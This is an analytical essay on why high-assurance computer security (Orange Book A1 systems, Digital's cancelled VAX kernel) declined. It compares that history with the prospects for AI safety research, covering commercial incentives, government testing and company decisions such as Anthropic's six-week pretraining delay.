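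Most of this evidence concerns multilevel security, only one of the policies a high-assurance system might enforce. The Orange Book tied the two together, so a customer who wanted strong proof had to take military-style labels with it. Customers who rejected the package might still have wanted the proof alone. Honeywell's estimate that A1 would enlarge its market by at most 5 percent over B3 is stronger evidence about demand for proof, because A1 added assurance to B3 but no security features.

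Schell provides some of the best support for Lipner. He told Yost that companies contributed almost nothing to the A1 requirements because they didn't believe in the market. Gemini at first aimed GEMSOS at B3, partly because it lacked staff for formal methods and partly because it, too, saw no market for A1. Gemini's biggest early contract came from the NSA's Blacker programme, which needed an A1 operating system.

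Still, "no market" is an incomplete explanation when the intended customer is a government. The Orange Book strategy depended on officials requiring the higher classes when they bought computers. Vendors complained that officials included strong security requirements in requests for proposals, then weakened or waived them. Demand was low partly because of those decisions. Schell's account of government interests is one possible explanation for them, and the availability of cheaper, more up-to-date alternatives is another.

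### System Z and the record under attack

Other critics argue that the approach itself was unsound, regardless of who wanted it. McLean used his System Z, which lowers every label at the first request, to challenge Bell and LaPadula's theorem that a system moving only between secure states never becomes insecure.

With all labels equal, nobody can read up or write down, so every later state counts as secure and the system is secure according to the theorem, even though an uncleared clerk can now read the war plans. McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the changes between states as well as the states themselves. Keeping the labels constant while the system runs, for example, would rule out System Z.

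Bell (1988), in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security*, rejected this kind of criticism. He argued that a model in computer security, as in physical science or engineering, is an abstraction that helps people think about a problem. In his view, the critic had confused this meaning of "model" with a different, foundational one, and had also made errors of reasoning.

Bell's defence is reasonable, but it limits what a buyer could learn from a proof. If the model was an aid to thinking, a proof that a design fitted it did not show that the model covered everything that mattered. Any competent evaluator would have rejected System Z, but would have had to rely on judgement, because the system provably fitted the model.

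System Z probably had little to do with the poor sales. The more damaging theoretical problem was also a practical one, because systems that followed the model strictly were unusable and each exemption from it weakened the guarantee. Lipner thinks the centre's leaders came to accept this, and that it was probably a factor in their shift to C2.

The poor record of evaluated products under attack is much weaker evidence about A1, because most of those products were at C2 or B1, and Schell had never expected such classes to stop a serious attacker. He told Yost that only Division A was meant to deal with subversion, in which an attacker plants malicious code in the system itself. He would have had the government pay in full only for A1 evaluations and perhaps share the cost of B3. But there were few A1 systems, so there is no large record of success to set against the failures of the others.

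Bellovin raises a harder problem for A1. After a worm spread across the internet in 1988, he reread the Orange Book and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the worm. He adds that most recent security problems have been in applications, which run outside the kernel. A kernel can stop a hijacked application from reaching data at a higher level, but not from misusing data it is allowed to use, which for an online shop may include every customer's card number.

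### Digital's cancelled kernel

Schell and Lipner use the same project as evidence. In 1981 Digital Equipment began planning a high-security virtual machine monitor for its VAX computers. A virtual machine monitor divides one computer into several simulated ones, each with its own operating system. Digital aimed for an A1 rating and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full trials outside the company did not begin until late 1989. Digital cancelled the project in 1990.

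Schell described government export controls as a major reason for the project's cancellation. He quoted Karger, who had worked on the project and called the controls "extremely onerous". But Karger's claim about their effect was narrower than Schell's. He wrote that they "would likely have interfered" with many possible sales. Lipner, the responsible manager who had decided to cancel the project, attributed the decision to an insufficient market.

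These explanations overlap, since export controls make a market smaller, but Lipner's explains more of the facts. By 1990 the VAX model for which Digital had built the kernel was old, slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The system did not support Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, because the developers had left it out to save time. Customers were also moving from shared computers to individual workstations. Digital had plans to fix these faults, but Lipner did not believe that sales would repay the cost, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. Looser export rules would not have helped with any of these problems.

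The case supports Schell's complaint about export policy but not his claim about commercial vested interests, because neither man described a company that wanted the kernel to fail. It also points to an obstacle that didn't depend on anyone's bad intentions, which is that building and checking a system to A1 standards took so long that the result was out of date before anyone could buy it.

Both men had something at stake. Schell had sold GEMSOS, and in 2014 he was still an executive of Aesec, a start-up that offered verifiably secure platforms. Blaming hostile interests for the decline reflected better on his products than blaming a lack of customer demand. Lipner had cancelled Digital's kernel and later created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a process for making ordinary commercial software more secure. Both decisions look better if high assurance never had a market. But Lipner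 had also spent more than 15 years on multilevel systems, so he was judging much of his own career.

On the available evidence, weak demand explains more of the decline than vested interests do. It accounts for the commercial failures cited on both sides of the argument and for Schell's early doubts about A1, and much of the evidence for it comes from sales and business decisions. Schell's case is strongest where government policy weakened demand further, through export controls and perhaps MISSI.

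### What the decline cost

One consequence was the duplication of equipment that multilevel systems were supposed to end. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the American military headquarters in Tampa, Florida, had to connect to the networks of many coalition partners. Meushaw and Simard report that the equipment this required strained the available space and power. The NSA offered NetTop, which ran several separate simulated computers on one machine, to reduce the amount of equipment. NetTop gave lower assurance than the agency's usual products and was still not widely used by 2008.

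Knowledge was also lost. Lipner believes that the detailed design documents and code for Digital's kernel are gone, leaving a handful of papers and some patents. Neumann points to an older loss, the protections in Multics, which from 1965 had hardware and software tools against stack buffer overflows. In these errors, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data and overwrites whatever is stored next to it, which can let attackers take control of the program. The industry almost entirely ignored the Multics protections, and Neumann's institute is now working with Cambridge on a processor design, CHERI, that brings similar protection back. The decline of high assurance doesn't fully explain this loss, however, because the Multics tools required no formal proof.

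It is much harder to judge how many successful attacks the decline led to. The attacker Schell had in mind is skilled and well funded, and prefers to plant a trap door before the customer receives the product. Schell told Yost that when he visited Russia in about 1990, security officials there cared about little except this kind of "undisclosed functionality" in Western software. Ordinary good practice may not help against it. Installing updates promptly, for example, removes known flaws but would also install a trap door hidden in an update. A good trap door is designed to stay hidden, so Schell could not show how often such attacks succeed.

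## The comparison with AI safety research, 2014 to 2026

Muehlhauser's interview with Schell never mentions AI. The comparison comes from MIRI's reason for conducting the interview. *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) describes MIRI's aim as doing research now that would help humanity manage AI-related events "at least a few decades away". That plan makes sense only if research done decades ahead can help, and MIRI didn't know whether it could.

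Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to develop an objection to the institute's mission. Sinick explained in *Can we know what to do about AI?* that, according to this objection, even if AI was somewhat likely to arrive in the second half of the century, nobody could know so early what to do about it. Sinick looked at past attempts to plan decades ahead. MIRI published the findings after Sinick had examined only a few cases and warned that it could not yet draw confident conclusions.

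In one case, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius derived, more than a century ago, the equation that climate scientists still use to relate temperature to carbon dioxide. But he greatly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to do more good than harm. Most people ignored him. If they had acted on his predictions, they might have burned fuel faster. In a more encouraging case, a think tank that the Ford Foundation set up in India seemed to achieve nothing for ten years and then, by one economist's account, shaped the country's successful response to its 1991 financial crisis. Sinick found nobody who could confirm the story. Muehlhauser's question to Schell, nine months after MIRI published these findings, looks like part of the same search.

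MIRI already doubted that AI developers would use its results. In a strategy discussion that MIRI (2014) published, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to a dangerous AI project 30 years later with results that would make its AI safe. He thought developers would have to design for safety from the ground up. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in AI at Stanford, thought developers could add safety later if researchers did more technical work on it, while building it in from the start would take the least research but much more persuasion. High-assurance security had needed a great deal of both research and persuasion.

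### The same question to Millen, Steinhardt and Eckersley

Muehlhauser asked Jonathan Millen, a covert-channel specialist who had joined MITRE in 1969, almost the same question he had asked Schell. In the interview, which MIRI also published, Millen did not give a "definite yes". He said that in computer security somebody usually notices an existing weakness, and nobody knows how long attackers will take to exploit it. He considered long efforts to remove such weaknesses risky because the results may prove inadequate or other problems may become more important.

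Millen's example was an attack on internet connections. Computers number the data they send each other, and an attacker who guesses the numbers can take over somebody else's connection. A researcher described the attack in 1985, an attacker used it in 1995, and Bellovin recommended changes to the standards in 1996. Millen said a widespread solution had only recently come within reach, although engineers had known most of what they needed from early on. He blamed only the difficulty of getting standards updated, so nobody was obviously at fault for the slow uptake.

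Millen also questioned Muehlhauser's belief that Lampson had described the confinement problem a decade or two before anyone exploited it. Theft through a covert channel leaves the original data in place, and victims rarely admit it happened. Robert Morris, a former chief scientist of the centre where Schell had been deputy director, once told a workshop that real attacks had occurred but would not give details. The warning time may therefore have been shorter than Muehlhauser thought.

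In 2015 Muehlhauser moved to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and began asking directly about AI. He wanted to know whether any computer security research looked unimportant in the near term but might take decades to complete and matter greatly once AI was much more advanced.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015*, Steinhardt said that computer scientists could formally verify only specific, low-level requirements, such as that a program never reads data outside its permitted range. They lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated requirements about the real world. The Bell-LaPadula rule against reading up can be written in one line, as L(s) ≥ L(o). No one could write a comparable line for "give honest advice", so no one could prove that a system met that requirement. In an earlier conversation with Muehlhauser, summarised in MIRI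 (2014), Steinhardt said that few researchers worked on this problem because they saw no good approach to it, and that people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was more concerned with how long checking would take. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, he thought it an open question whether researchers could do general work in advance, which might let developers deploy a new AI system within months, or would have to examine each system separately, which might take years. Eckersley also expected that AI would run on insecure hardware unless engineers rebuilt it from the ground up. He noted that companies typically rewarded AI researchers for being first to solve a problem and gave them little reason to work on security.

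### From Schell's history to a forecast about AI

None of these conversations turned Schell's history into a forecast about AI. A reader who wants one has to reason roughly as follows:

1. Making advanced AI safe may take decades of serial research, so the work has to start early.
2. Computer security researchers started early, and their work partly succeeded.
3. Buyers and funders mostly did not take up the results.
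4. The causes of that neglect also act on AI.
5. AI developers will therefore probably neglect early safety research too.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI safety needs decades. *A non-exhaustive list of some reasons why I strongly disagree*, posted in an online discussion, argues that if a small group could solve the problems in a few decades, a large part of the AI field could solve them in a fraction of the time once it took the danger seriously. This argument is weak if each step of the research depends on the one before it. Another argument is that developers could use more capable AI to improve safety measures. That argument is stronger than it was in 2014, because AI has begun to shorten individual steps, including writing software proofs.

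Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower AI development. He does not believe that researchers, even with AI helping them, are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend).

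Security research did partly succeed, though the Air Force already needed the results when the work began. That success depended on a kernel small enough to analyse completely. In 2014 Muehlhauser hoped for something similar in AI, a system that used whatever methods worked for vision and movement but made decisions with a small, formally verified core, perhaps a few orders of magnitude larger than seL4.

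Today's leading models have no such core. Their behaviour depends on enormous numbers of values learned in training. Berger and Oehlsen point out in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the leading companies admit they don't understand how their systems work internally. A verified kernel can still limit which files and networks a model reaches, but it can't establish whether the model's advice is honest.

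### Commercial incentives

The forecast depends most on whether the causes are the same in both fields, and Schell's main cause does not apply well to AI. Schell blamed firms that made money from flaws, but an AI developer gains little from a model's misbehaviour. It gains from releasing a capable model before its rivals do, and safety work can hinder that.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Berger and Oehlsen, who run Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), say that firms have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in AI safety, and that AI's growing economic importance has created well-financed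 opposition to many safety efforts. That opposition is the closest parallel to the vested interests Schell described. However, Coefficient Giving funds AI safety work and has its own reasons to describe the field as neglected.

Slow checking is also a competitive disadvantage. Digital's kernel was obsolete before anyone could buy it, and American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If Eckersley's pessimistic case is right and each system needs years of study, a company that studied its systems properly would be selling a model several generations old.

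Lipner's explanation, weak demand, applies to AI more easily than Schell's. Customers can notice that a model makes mistakes or refuses reasonable requests, but they have much more trouble judging the chance of a rare disaster. Because most of the victims would be other people, customers also have little reason to pay to prevent one. Even developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do before they build it. Better tests would help, but they might not create demand, as Honeywell's low estimate of the extra market for A1 suggests.

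Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that companies can create the missing pressure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of "market-like forces", which work mainly through recruitment. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. High-assurance security had no comparable competition for staff. Mowshowitz likes Amodei's idea but suspects that some recruits name a practice only to show that they fit in. He also objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence while its own safety standards remain inadequate.

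### Governments and standards

Governments want AI to be both safer and more capable. Schell told Muehlhauser that the US government lost its sense of urgency about skilled attackers when the cold war ended. International rivalry over AI, by contrast, is growing, and it strengthens both aims. Berger and Oehlsen, who think it very important that democracies stay ahead, write that governments, especially those of the United States and China, have made AI competitiveness a priority since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

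But governments have also started to test AI models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced that American and British government institutes would help test the company's most advanced models. A presidential order directs the NSA to work with other agencies on a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The results determine which models a government review covers before release. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* supports the testing but criticises the order for leaving the review voluntary, because developers can refuse to take part.

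The voluntary review has the same weakness as the Orange Book's higher classes, which officials could waive. The NSA's role raises the equities issue again, because the agency may have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, draws a similar warning from civilian history. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), successor to the bureau where Walker had wanted to put his evaluation centre, tried to establish federal software standards in the 1970s and 1980s and then gave up. Choi traces NIST's present approach to AI, which is voluntary and has no concrete metrics, to that failure. If he is right, lawmakers who want to protect companies that follow NIST's guidance from lawsuits are relying on standards that require very little.

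Microsoft began collecting lessons for AI testing from eight other fields in December 2024, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the study on cybersecurity. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Baker starts where Schell's history does, with time-sharing and the military's worries about it. Many experts were sure the answer was to set security standards and test systems against them. Baker thinks this is still the closest thing to an answer, but calls it "at best a partial success". He attributes its failures partly to the politics of the period and expects them to show a good deal about how AI standards will succeed and fail.

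In *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, Microsoft's summary of the project, Baker adds that early choices in such schemes often reflect the time they were made, and the experts agreed that such choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book's labels, for example, were designed for shared mainframes. An AI standard written around today's chatbots could become outdated in the same way. Microsoft has a stake in this lesson because it would have to comply with whatever rules governments adopt.

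### Research inside the companies

The biggest difference from Schell's field is that AI companies pay for much of the safety research. High-assurance researchers mostly worked outside the computer makers and had to persuade them to use the results. A safety researcher at an AI company can work directly on its next model. That removes part of the problem Yudkowsky foresaw, but the research depends on the company's priorities.

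In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Schell complained of a similar problem in computer security, a persistent decision not to apply resources. But the knowledge did not disappear as it did with Digital's kernel, since Leike went on to lead similar research at Anthropic.

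Another difference is that AI methods change quickly enough to make early results irrelevant. The reference monitor of 1972 still made sense when the seL4 team finished its proof in 2009, because computers still ran programs that asked for access to data. MIRI's early work had less to build on. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, two years after Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety. Steinhardt told Muehlhauser in 2014 that he could not persuade AI researchers that MIRI's work on decision theory was relevant, because he didn't think so himself. Developers who ignore such results may have judged them correctly, in which case Schell's explanation isn't needed.

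The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and communications ahead of research, at a time when the institute thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. This change supports the view that the work takes a long time, but it is poor evidence that developers neglect finished results. MIRI stopped emphasizing research before it had any equivalent of the working kernel that Schell's field failed to get customers to adopt.

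### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best recent evidence against the forecast is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Amodei announced the delay in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (the learned values that make up the model). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

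Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what safety costs a company over several years.

Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought this figure slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to help develop its successors. If the company did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly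 all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These estimates measure how much time the world gains, whereas Amodei's stated purpose was to improve one model's alignment and security. Six weeks could be enough to fix a known weakness but far too short for the serial research MIRI had in mind. The decision shows that a leading company will accept some delay for safety without a disaster to force it. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz says that it sometimes does this, but not always.

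### One case chosen by asking for examples

Even if every cause of the decline in high-assurance security also applied to AI safety research, Schell's history could not show how likely that research is to succeed. Muehlhauser asked for cases in which people had started early, and Schell named one in which he had played a leading part. Anyone estimating how often early research succeeds would need a list of such efforts chosen without regard to outcome, including forgotten ones. Schell doubted that anyone would find many examples.

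Sinick met the same objection when he described his project. A commenter on *Can we know what to do about AI?* said that the ratio of successes to failures in a set of chosen cases was almost meaningless. Sinick thought "meaningless" too strong and replied that he was not simply counting, because systematic differences between the successes and the failures could still be interesting. A single case does not allow that comparison. Larger sets can also be difficult to use. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge as right or wrong.
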